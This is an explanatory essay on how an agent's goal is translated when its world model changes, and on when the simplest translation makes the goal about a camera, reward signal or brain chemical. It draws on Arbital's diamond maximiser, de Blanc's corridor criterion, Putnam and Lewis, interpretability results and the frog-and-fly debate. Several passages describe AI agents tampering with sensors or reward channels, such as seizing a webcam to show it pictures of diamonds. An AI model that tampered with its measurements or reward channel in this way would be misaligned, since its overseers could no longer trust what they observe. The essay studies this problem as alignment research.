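# When the simplest translation of a goal lands on a sensor, a reward signal or a brain chemical

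## Restating a goal in a new picture of the world

An agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, acts on a picture of what the world contains and holds its goals in terms of that picture. The states, objects and laws in the picture make up the agent's *ontology*, which changes as the agent learns. Chemists once treated the carbon atom as a basic unit of matter, but later chemists knew that it was made of a nucleus and electrons, and the nucleus turned out to have parts too. A goal stated in the old terms then needs restating in the new ones. An *ontology mapping* is a rule that does this by translating states or concepts of one ontology into those of another. In 2011, Peter de Blanc gave the name "ontological crisis" to the situation in which an agent's goal refers to things that its new model of the world does not contain.

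Several translations of a goal will usually fit everything the agent has met so far, and a natural way to choose among them is to take the simplest. But sometimes the simplest translation turns a goal about the world into one about a camera reading, a reward signal or a brain chemical, so that "make people happy" becomes "raise dopamine". Whether to expect this depends on the candidate translations and on what "simple" means.

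### The diamond maximiser

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. In the example, a program's goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond looks easy to specify, since its amount is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's model represents each atom by an integer for its type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function, the rule that scores possible futures, counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent then learns nuclear physics from experiments, and its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects. The common-sense response would be to decide that a carbon atom was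 "really" a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but does not propose a formula for it.

Two designs show how restating a goal can fail. Both start from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs. The first design allows only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms, so that the diamond-counting function always has something to count. After enough quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that still fits is that the world contains a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer, and it is not obvious what it would do.

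Ordinary AIXI has a different problem. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and the only part of each program with a known meaning is the stream of inputs it predicts. A program might contain an accurate model of every atom, but there is no general method for finding the diamonds in that model. The designers can therefore write goals only about inputs. If they ask for pictures of diamonds, the agent can meet that goal by building a device that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

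A practical agent would meet this problem long before it discovered new physics. It would represent some things as atoms and others as wings or walls, and, as Arbital points out, it is likely to find a better way to represent diamonds well before it finds a better theory of matter. Even a good translation leaves some questions open. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old goal did not distinguish between the two, and physics alone cannot settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count.

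The diamond goal is a *world-directed goal*: it concerns how things are outside the agent's inputs. Pictures of diamonds are a *sensory proxy*, a measured quantity that normally accompanies what someone values. Sensory proxies come in three kinds:

- an observation channel, such as the webcam feed;
- a reward signal, such as a number that the agent receives when it does well;
- a neural correlate, such as a dopamine level that tends to rise when a person is happy.

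The *intended mapping* keeps the goal about the thing originally valued. A *proxy mapping* fits the familiar cases equally well but makes the goal about a sensory proxy. An agent could behave the same under either mapping as long as the webcam works and nobody interferes with it. The two mappings lead to different behavior when *tampering* is possible, which means changing a sensor, measurement or reward channel so that it no longer reports what it was meant to. An agent with the proxy goal may gain a great deal by tampering, while an agent that wants the diamonds themselves gains nothing from a false picture of them.

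### Why the choice needs a rule

It is not enough for a mapping to make everything the agent was told about diamonds true. Philosophers of language have tried the corresponding standard for words, and it fails badly.

In logic, an interpretation of a theory assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. Hilary Putnam asked what could make one interpretation the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) lays out his model-theoretic argument, which starts from a theory that passes every possible test. If the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some assignment of its words to those things makes every sentence in it true. This holds whatever else is true of the world, so a theory's being true under some interpretation shows very little about the world.

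A companion argument shows how easily the rival interpretations arise. Let p be any one-to-one reshuffling of all the objects in the world. Suppose "cat" and "mat" are reinterpreted so that each applies to p(x) exactly when it used to apply to x, and "on" so that it relates p(x) to p(y) exactly when it used to relate x to y. Then "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value, because a cat x is on a mat y exactly when p(x) and p(y) satisfy the reinterpreted words. If the remaining words are reinterpreted in the same way, every other sentence keeps its truth value too. In Putnam's version, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees.

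Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepted that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, and concluded that something besides the theory must constrain what words refer to. Putnam had already objected that a description of the extra constraint is "just more theory", which a deviant interpretation can also make true. Lewis replied that an interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, which is a stronger demand than making a description of it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers seem to side with Lewis, but it is an open question whether some newer defences of Putnam succeed.

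Adding "by diamond I mean the mineral, not the picture" to a goal doesn't settle what "diamond" refers to, because a mapping that is free to reinterpret "mineral" and "picture" can satisfy that sentence too. The programmer has to restrict which mappings are allowed.

Lewis proposed restricting interpretations by a kind of simplicity. Some classes of things follow real divisions in nature, others are miscellaneous, and many fall in between. Other things equal, the better interpretation is the one whose words pick out less miscellaneous classes. The class of silver things is less miscellaneous than the class of metal things, which is less miscellaneous than the class of green things. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argued that this preference follows directly from Lewis's general account of simplicity, and then found conditions under which it fails. If the world is complex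 enough and the language simple enough, the rule can give words definite but wrong meanings. The worry about goals, in its most general form, is that the rule picks a single mapping and that mapping is a bad one.

Putnam's argument also applies to a proposal for reading the contents of AI systems. Engineers train one network to predict what will happen, for instance to a diamond in a guarded vault. They then train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about what the first one represents, using answers that people believe to be correct. Training therefore searches for a reading of the predictor's internal states that makes those answers true, and in a large network there may be a great many such readings. Fitting the answers does not by itself favour the reading that connects "diamond" with the predictor's representation of the diamond, so something else in the training would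 have to. More questions and answers will eliminate some of the other readings, but those that remain will fit the new answers too.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have met the same difficulty in the laboratory. One of their tools, causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher picks a mapping between the network's internal activations and the algorithm's variables. They run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly carry a variable with those from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping the test is empty: any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof rests on five assumptions:

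- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs leave different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, each possible output has some activation pattern that produces it;
- the network's neurons can be grouped in an order that fits the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, an unlimited mapping can recover the whole input from the activations and write back whatever pattern produces the required output, so the mapping performs the computation that we attribute to the network.

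This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model must name the recipient when one of two people gives something to the other. Flexible mappings perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to small trained models that never learned the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the mapping's training data, which partly revealed that the matches were empty. Linear mappings reflected what the largest model could do more closely than flexible ones did. The researchers found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for using linear mappings.

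A follow-up shows that linearity is not enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent model of English should contain: masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They found it using a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. One direction in the model's activations separated "man" from "woman", an unrelated direction pushed the verb towards the plural, and the mapping linked the two. In a second experiment, on two-digit addition, a similar mapping seemed to locate the step in which the model carries the one. Deleting the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model probably had not been using those dimensions to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes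 that even perfect agreement in such tests does not establish where in the network each variable sits.

### Three measures of simplicity

Fitting the data therefore cannot determine which mapping to use, so people usually add a preference for simple ones. They mean at least three different things by this preference.

The *description length* of a mapping or hypothesis, the usual formal measure of its simplicity, is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. For a mapping, this is the length of the shortest program in that language that computes it. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, description lengths differ by at most a constant, the size of a program that translates one into the other, but when the competing mappings are short, that constant can determine which is shortest. The intended mapping is short in a language with a built-in word for diamond,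 but if the only built-in words are for the agent's inputs, as is roughly the case for AIXI, the mapping to the webcam is short instead.

The *smallest-change criterion* selects the mapping under which the old and new models' predictions differ least, regardless of the mapping's length. If the old model predicted that diamonds last, the new translation of "diamond" should refer to something that lasts.

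The computation a mapping requires is the time or memory an agent uses to apply it. This differs from the length of the program, since a short program can run for years and a huge lookup table can answer at once. Arbital describes a bounded version of AIXI that limits the two separately, admitting only programs shorter than l bits that run in less time than t.

The three measures disagree in a toy case where a stone lies on a tray. The agent's old model records only whether the stone is a diamond, and its one law is that this never changes by itself. The new model contains 1,000 atomic sites, which are bonded if the stone is a diamond and unbonded otherwise, except that at each step heat puts any given site in the wrong state with probability 1 in 100. The new model also predicts the output of a camera, which errs at 1 step in 1,000, by tracing a million rays of light. Because the camera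 is one of the agent's inputs, its output has a reserved 4-bit name. Reading a single site takes a 4-bit instruction and a 10-bit address, and a loop that counts all the bonded sites takes 25 bits.

| "Diamond" translated as | Description length | Computing steps | How often the reading changes by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera shows a diamond | 4 bits | 1,000,000 | about 2 steps in 1,000 |
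| More than half the sites are bonded | 25 bits | 1,000 | practically never |
| Site 613 is bonded | 14 bits | 1 | about 2 steps in 100 |

The camera has the shortest description, and site 613 takes the least computation. The count of bonds, which is the intended mapping, wins only on the smallest-change criterion, because the camera is slightly unreliable. If the camera never erred, it would narrowly win on prediction too. These figures all describe an undisturbed tray. If somebody holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens, the camera's reading and the bond count will differ, but records of undisturbed trays don't show this.

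To work out where a translated goal will land, one has to answer four questions:

1. Which mappings are the candidates?
2. Which measure of simplicity ranks them?
3. Which mapping wins on that measure, the intended one or a proxy?
4. If a proxy wins, what added constraint would exclude it and still leave the intended mapping standing?

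## The corridor: keeping a goal with the smallest change

In the example of the stone on the tray, only the smallest-change criterion selected the count of bonds over the camera. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which gave the problem its name, presents a formal version of that criterion.

De Blanc first considered avoiding translation by stating an agent's goal purely in percepts, the inputs it gets through its sensors. Percepts keep the same form when the agent's model changes, so the goal never needs restating. AIXI, for example, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. But an agent's builders care about the changes it makes to its environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent whose goal depends on an external reward system may also try to manipulate that system. De Blanc therefore wanted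 the goal to be about the environment, which means it has to be translated when the model changes.

He illustrated the difficulty with a program that keeps a region of space at a set temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, but a quantum model of the same region may contain no atoms. To make progress, he turned to much smaller models, in which a programmer can write down every state by hand.

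### Two models and the maps between them

A finite state model has a limited number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent makes a move, the model enters a state that depends on the move and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Chance can play a part in both the change of state and the reading. Two kinds of matrix describe the whole model:

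- For each possible move x there is a transition matrix Tˣ. Column j gives the probability of each next state if the agent makes move x in state j.
- There is one output matrix A. Column j gives the probability of each sensor reading in state j.

The subscript 0 marks the old model and the subscript 1 the new one. The two models can have different numbers of states but must have the same moves and sensor readings, which de Blanc treats as fixed properties of the agent's body.

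The goal is a utility function U that gives a number to each old state. To score a new state, the agent needs to know which old state it corresponds to, so the map φ runs backwards, from new states to old ones. It can also split its answer, matching a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The translated goal is the composition U∘φ, which scores each new state j by averaging over the old states i:

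(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i)

If the first of those two old states is worth 1 and the second is worth nothing, the new state is worth 0.7.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states perfectly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly perfect. He therefore introduced a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ. He then looked for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible.

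To test a single move, we use φ to map a new state to the corresponding old state, predict the result of the move with the old model, and map the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. We also run the test in the other direction, using the new model to reproduce the old model's predictions. Computer scientists call two systems that can match each other's steps in this way bisimilar. The sensor readings should also agree, so A₀φ, the old model's predicted readings for each new state, should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

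De Blanc measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. Suppose events follow the probabilities P but somebody predicts them using Q. The penalty for each event is −ln of the probability that Q gave it, so surprising events carry larger penalties. The divergence D(P‖Q) is the average extra penalty from using Q instead of P. It is zero if the two agree and infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen. When P gives a single event probability 1, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that Q gives to that event.

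The criterion chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this sum as small as possible, where D adds up the divergences of all the columns of a matrix:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The paper's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the observation terms, but the dimensions of those matrices do not match, so the version above follows the paper's text instead.

### From four locations to five

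In the old model, the agent stands in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The agent wants to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc thought that the agent should still stand at the right end. At a stretch, it might stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected. To find the best maps he used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the sum. This can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, so he ran it ten times and took the best result. Its φ was:

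| New location | Old location it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else, as intuition suggests.

The match is imperfect because the new corridor has five locations and the old one has four. Suppose the agent steps right from new location 2. The map φ takes that location to old location 2, and the old model predicts a move to old location 3. But φ⁻¹ sends old location 3 to new location 4 with probability 0.715 and to new location 3, the correct answer, with probability 0.283. This error adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the sum. All errors of this kind involve the middle of the corridor, where the agent has nothing to gain or lose.

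The sensor readings determine how the two ends are matched. New location 5 always produces the reading "right end", and the only old state that does so is the old right end, so matching it to any other state would carry an infinite penalty. New location 4, one step short, can't be matched to the old right end because it never produces an end reading. The readings also prevent the agent from matching the corridor in reverse, which would preserve the layout but swap the two ends.

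In this example, the observation terms alone are enough to place the goal. Standing at the right end always coincides with seeing the reading "right end", so the corridor cannot show what happens to the goal when one occurs without the other.

### What early readers objected to

Within days of the paper's appearance, readers discussed it on LessWrong, a forum widely read in AI alignment (its *ontological crisis* page lists a thread from 21 May 2011). One commenter thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm was premature, if not doomed. Another liked the idea of minimising differences to the extent that it follows Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, but found much of the method unmotivated. The criterion favours simplicity in that it keeps the change in predictions small, but it doesn't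 penalise a complicated φ, so it may select a map with a very long description.

The second commenter also asked why the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which set of probabilities comes first. In the corridor, putting the translated prediction first would make the divergence infinite whenever that prediction gave any probability to a move that never happens. A four-location corridor cannot reproduce every move in a five-location one exactly, so every map would have an infinite sum and the criterion could not be used to choose between them. This is a reason to prefer the order de Blanc used, but not to prefer this divergence to other measures.

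A later reader worried about goals that come in degrees. Suppose an agent wants to get as far along a line as possible and discovers that the line has 100 positions, not 10. If φ assigns each block of ten new positions to one old position, the translated utility rises in steps, and the agent gains nothing by moving within a block. Someone replied that φ can map a new position partly to each of two old ones, which smooths the steps. In the corridor, if the four old locations were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

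The same reader thought agents would rarely need to construct φ from nothing, since the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. De Blanc himself had called the method ad hoc and too demanding to compute for large models.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes another way to give an agent goals about its environment. The designer describes the kinds of object that matter, and the agent looks for them in the model it has learned. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps looking. De Blanc's criterion instead returns the closest map available, even if it is poor, although a large remaining sum would be a warning. Research on natural latents, which are summaries that different models of the same world can share, looks for conditions that guarantee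 a good translation.

### A screen in the corridor

The calculations from here on extend de Blanc's example. They are new here and do not appear in the paper.

A variant of the new model has a sixth state, in which the agent stands in front of a screen showing the right end of the corridor. A step right from location 4 leads to the real end or to the screen with equal probability. From either one, another step right leaves the agent in place and a step left takes it back to location 4. The sensors never make mistakes, and at the screen they always read "right end".

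Let p be the weight that φ gives to matching the screen with the old right end. Because the old right end is worth 1 and every other old state is worth 0, p is also the value of the screen under the translated goal. No other old state produces the reading "right end", so the old model predicts the screen's reading with probability p, and the observation term rises by −ln p. This increase is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, 4.6 when p is 1 in 100, and infinite when p is 0. Lowering p does not reduce the transition terms, because the agent's moves work at the screen just as they do at the real end. The criterion therefore sets p to 1, which gives the screen full value.

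Adding a fake end to the old model and giving it a utility of zero doesn't prevent this if the fake end has the same readings and moves as the real one. Two ways of matching the old model to the new are then equally good, because matching real with real and fake with fake gives exactly the same sum as swapping them. De Blanc wanted φ to ignore the names of states, and nothing else distinguishes the two maps. The same difficulty arises in Putnam's reshuffling argument, where exchanging what the words refer to leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged.

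The real end and the screen are *observationally equivalent states*, meaning they give the same sensor readings now and after every possible sequence of actions (or, where chance is involved, the same readings with the same probabilities). No criterion that compares models only by their moves and readings can distinguish such states.

Engineers sometimes want to merge states. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes agents that learn from camera images with irrelevant movement in the background. In that paper, two states are bisimilar if they yield the same rewards and each action leads from them to states that are also bisimilar. Merging bisimilar states removes the background and keeps everything the agent needs to make decisions. Because the comparison includes rewards, states with different rewards stay separate. De Blanc's sum compares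 only moves and readings, so it can merge two states even when the whole goal depends on the difference between them.

One response is that no sensible goal depends on a difference that nobody could ever detect. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gave an example in which two states always look the same but one is worth more. An agent that does not know which one cannot find out, however long it experiments. Kosoy proposed attaching rewards to "instrumental states", which are defined by what the agent would observe after each possible course of action. Two states that would always produce the same observations are then the same instrumental state, so they have the same reward.

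This is less restrictive than a goal about percepts, because the agent does not need to see the reward while earning it. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this ruins the paperclips, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. Its goal can still be about the paperclips, because opening the shutter is an experiment that would reveal them. Kosoy proved that every reward of this kind has some experiment that gives a correct estimate of it on average.

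Kosoy also doubted that de Blanc's map would always produce such a reward, and suggested instead extending a goal from an old model to new ones by choosing the extension with the shortest description. In the corridor, however, one very short extension is to look once and score 1 for the reading "right end", which fits the old goal perfectly and gives the screen full value.

A physical screen is rarely equivalent to the end of a corridor under every possible action. For instance, the agent might knock it over by stepping forward. The transition terms would then count against matching the screen with the old right end, and the screen's value could fall. With perfect sensors it could not fall to zero, because the observation term is still infinite at zero. The criterion can give the screen zero value only if sensor errors are possible or another state in the old model can produce the same reading.

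### How many sensors are enough

Now give the agent k sensors, each of which reports either "right end" or "not the right end". According to the old model, each one is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The screen fools j of them, so that those j always report "right end" while the other k − j always report "not the right end". Counting only the observation term for the screen, the two possible translations cost:

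- **The screen counts as the end:** (k − j)(−ln ε) + j(−ln(1 − ε))
- **The screen does not count as the end:** j(−ln ε) + (k − j)(−ln(1 − ε))

In each case, every sensor that disagrees with the translation contributes −ln ε, which is large when errors are rare, and every sensor that agrees contributes almost nothing. For five sensors that are each wrong 1 time in 100, the costs are:

| Sensors fooled | Screen counts as the end | Screen does not count |
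|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 23.0 |

Extra sensors help until the screen fools most of them. With two of the five fooled, the translation with the smaller change gives the screen no value, and with three fooled it gives the screen full value. An intermediate value would not reduce the change in either case. With j of k sensors fooled, the two changes differ by (k − 2j) ln((1 − ε)/ε), so more accurate sensors widen the difference without altering how many a screen must fool. If the sensors also make their usual errors in front of the screen, 13.8 and 9.2 become 13.5 and 9.0, and the choice is the same.

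Engineers who design systems to withstand sabotaged sensors have found a similar limit. *Robust State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks* (2016) proves that one way of combining sensors withstands an attack if fewer than half of them are compromised, and fails if more than half are. But *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes two methods that can, under certain conditions, recover a system's exact state even when attackers control more than half of its sensors.

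*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) proves a related result for an agent that can learn the reward of one state while in another. If the reports it receives are corrupt in at most q states and it can check a reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote gives the right answer. The agent can also rely on a single state if it knows that reports received there are sound. Without such assumptions, it cannot tell a world with no corruption from one in which every report is corrupt in a consistent way.

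De Blanc's criterion can also use a trusted sensor. Suppose the old model gives one of the five sensors an error rate of 1 in a billion and the other four an error rate of 1 in 100. If the screen fools only those four, the penalty is about 20.8 for counting it as the end and 18.4 for not counting it, so the screen isn't counted, in line with the trusted sensor. But a screen that fools only the trusted sensor also gets full value, even though the other four indicate otherwise.

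The sensors must already be part of the old model, because de Blanc left open what to do when an agent's sensors change. They also need to work in different ways. Five cameras facing the same screen will probably all be wrong together, whereas fooling a camera, a touch sensor and a wheel that measures distance would take a separate trick for each. (The philosopher Fred Dretske used several sensory routes to one object to argue that a signal can stand for the object itself.) The calculation treats errors as independent, so it leaves out the chance that one trick fools several sensors, and it takes its error rates from normal use. A camera that has been wrong once in a million readings of an ordinary corridor may still be very easy to fool with a photograph.

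## The frog and the fly: does a signal stand for the object or the stimulus?

Philosophers of mind have their own version of the choice between the end of the corridor and the reading "right end". An animal's brain receives only signals from the senses, yet some of its states seem to be about objects outside the body. The usual example is a frog. When a fly passes, its image moves across the frog's retina, cells in the visual system fire, and the frog shoots out its tongue. It will also catch and swallow a metal pellet. Philosophers call what a state represents its content, and the firing could have any of these contents:

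- there is a fly, or there is food;
- there is a small, dark, moving thing;
- there is a certain pattern on the retina.

The frog makes a mistake about the pellet only on the first reading. Choosing between the first two readings means deciding which property of the object the frog represents. The third raises a different difficulty, the *distality problem*, which is to explain why a state represents a distant object and not some nearer stage in the chain of causes between the object and the brain. People clearly represent distant objects. Someone who sees a chair across the room may walk over and sit on it, which would make no sense if they saw only a pattern of light.

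### Why causes and probabilities leave the choice open

The simplest causal theory is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Flies reliably cause the frog's cells to fire, but so do the retinal patterns that flies produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* considers counting only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the causes of some mistakes, such as a fox taken for a dog at dusk, but it doesn't exclude the retinal image, because a dog seen in good light still produces one.

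According to informational theories, a state represents what it makes certain, or at least more probable. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined theories that rely only on causes and probabilities. Such a theory should imply that the frog's state represents "a fly" rather than "a fly or a pellet", since otherwise the frog could never mistake a pellet for a fly. It should also imply that the state represents the fly rather than the retinal pattern. They tested eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them, and none met both requirements.

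On one of the eight theories, a state means whatever is most probable given that state. "A fly or a pellet" is always at least as probable as "a fly", so this theory can never single out the fly. On another, a state means whatever makes the state itself most probable. If the frog responds more reliably to flies than to pellets, "a fly" does rank above "a fly or a pellet" on this theory. But a fly affects the brain only through the retina, so the retinal pattern makes the brain state at least as probable as the fly does, and the fly can never rank above the retinal pattern. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, also conclude that such theories place content at the wrong point in the causal chain from object to brain.

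### Dretske's several routes

Fred Dretske's essay "Misrepresentation" (1986) starts with an organism even simpler than a frog. Some ocean bacteria cannot live with oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them down into oxygen-free mud. Anyone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a natural case of error, but it is an error only if the magnets are there to indicate oxygen-free mud. If they are there to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. Natural selection cannot separate the two, because the bacteria reach the mud by following the field. Dretske concluded that organisms with a single route to an object have "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation", in a passage quoted by Garson (2019), in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*

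Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one puts its brain into the same state, R. It would be arbitrary to say that R means only the sight or only the sound, since both produce it equally well. The snake is then the obvious candidate, but R also correlates with "the sight or the sound", so it could still stand for stimuli rather than the snake.

Dretske answered by appealing to learning. The rat may learn to associate a smell with snakes, and later some other sign, and each of these then also triggers R. At any one time a finite list of stimuli can trigger R, but the list can change as the rat learns, so no such list correctly describes what R stands for throughout the rat's life, whereas "a snake" does.

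This is close to an argument about description length. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing a stimulus takes 20 bits and describing a snake takes 50. Describing the stimuli takes fewer bits than describing the snake if there are one or two routes, but with three routes it takes 60 bits, while "a snake" still takes 50. The object is therefore the simpler translation when the routes are many and varied, and the stimulus is simpler when there is only one. The variety matters as much as the number, because ten views of a snake from slightly different angles share a short description in terms of the retina. They add much less to the total than a sight, a sound and a smell do.

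Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, made a similar comparison using the Akaike information criterion, a score that statisticians use to estimate how well a model will predict new data. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the existing data, minus 1 for each adjustable number in the model. In their example, one model attributes the frog's brain state to flies and has one adjustable number, while the other attributes it to ten retinal states and has ten. If the fly model gives the data a probability of 1/10 and the retinal model gives them 9/10, the scores are about −3.3 and −10.1, so the fly model scores higher despite its worse fit. Roche and Sober offer this as a way of weighing evidence about content, and leave open what gives a state its content.

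Two variations that are not in their paper reverse the result. In the first, all ten retinal states have the same effect on the brain, so one adjustable number covers them all, and with the same fit the retinal model scores about −1.1. In the second, the frog is observed ten times as often and the pattern stays the same. The difference in fit grows with the data but the penalties do not, so the scores become about −24.0 for the fly and −11.1 for the retina. Because the retina is closer to the brain state in the chain of causes, its model will usually fit better, and enough data will outweigh a fixed penalty. Dretske's argument therefore works only if the list of stimuli keeps growing.

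### Shorter ways to describe the stimuli

Unlike the Akaike score, description length penalises a list of ten stimuli even if they all have the same effect. But the penalty applies only if no shorter description covers the list, and there usually is one. For example, "whatever stimulus produces R" is short and includes every sign the rat will ever learn.

Requiring that the rat be able to make mistakes excludes that reading, since a state that means "whatever produces this state" is never wrong. But R might instead mean "a stimulus of a kind that the rat has learned to respond to in this way", which meets the requirement. The rat would then be wrong if a drug produced R, but right if a rubber snake did. This reading is nearly as short, covers new routes, and is still about stimuli.

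Garson defends Dretske by tying content to biological function. A critic might say that R has two contents, a lasting one (the snake) and a temporary one (the current list of stimuli). Garson replies that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning recruits, and that no mechanism found throughout the species has the function of responding to any particular list. This rules out every finite list as R's content, but it comes very close to the rubber-snake reading. Ruling out that reading too requires saying what the recruiting is for, and the natural answer is that it helps the rat avoid snakes.

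The dispute is still open. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, argues that Dretske's solution faces two basic problems, one empirical and the other about functions that change. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that bringing in learning does not ensure that a signal can be wrong either.

Many organisms also have too few routes for the argument to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) objects that if error requires learning, sensory systems that work from birth could never misrepresent anything. Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement by 1988.

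### What the signal is for

Ruth Millikan's theory works for innate systems because it bases a signal's content on how the animal uses the signal. The frog uses it to control its tongue. Natural selection favoured the system that moves the tongue because it brought in food, which it could do only when the signal coincided with food. The content is therefore "there is frog food", and not anything about retinal images or reflected light, since neither can feed a frog. The signal is wrong when a pellet triggers it, however few senses the frog has.

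One objection to Millikan's theory is that it allows a state to represent things the animal cannot detect. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, and as a result they escape predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The state spread through the population only because it kept the kimu away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory it means that there are no snorf nearby. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would hurry towards it. Millikan accepts this result and argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Pietroski thinks the kimu represent only red.

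Karen Neander's theory leads to Pietroski's conclusion about the kimu. She holds that a sensory signal represents what the system has the function of responding to. Natural selection favoured the frog's eyes for responding to small, dark, moving things, so the firing represents those. It cannot have favoured them for responding to nutritional value, because they cannot detect it. On this view the frog makes no mistake about the pellet, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand does.

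Neander added a condition about means and ends to rule out the retinal pattern as what the signal stands for. Natural selection favoured responding to the pattern because this was a means of responding to the thing that produced it. The frog does not respond to the thing in order to respond to its own retina. Under this condition, the signal stands for the more distant thing, even if the frog can detect it by only one route.

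But the condition can make a signal represent something too far back in the causal chain. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, proposed a revised theory in response to problems with Neander's. In one thought experiment of his, which Garson recounts, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to catch only the red insects. The toads respond to potassium by responding to red, so their visual state would represent potassium. Neander holds that perception represents the visible surfaces of things.

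Both theories also make content depend on history. Suppose a freak collision of particles produced an exact copy of a living person. The copy's brain would have no evolutionary past, so on most versions of the functional approach its states would represent nothing, even though the person's friends would notice no difference. Many people find this hard to believe. Defenders of the approach reply that intuitions about such a case are a poor guide to what representation is.

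### A response that holds steady

Schulte's theory keeps Neander's functions but adds that a signal can represent a distant object only if there is a *constancy mechanism*, a process that keeps the response fixed while the stimulus varies. For example, a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on your retina grows. A toad has midbrain cells that respond to worms across many different retinal patterns, so the normal cause of their firing is the worm rather than any single pattern.

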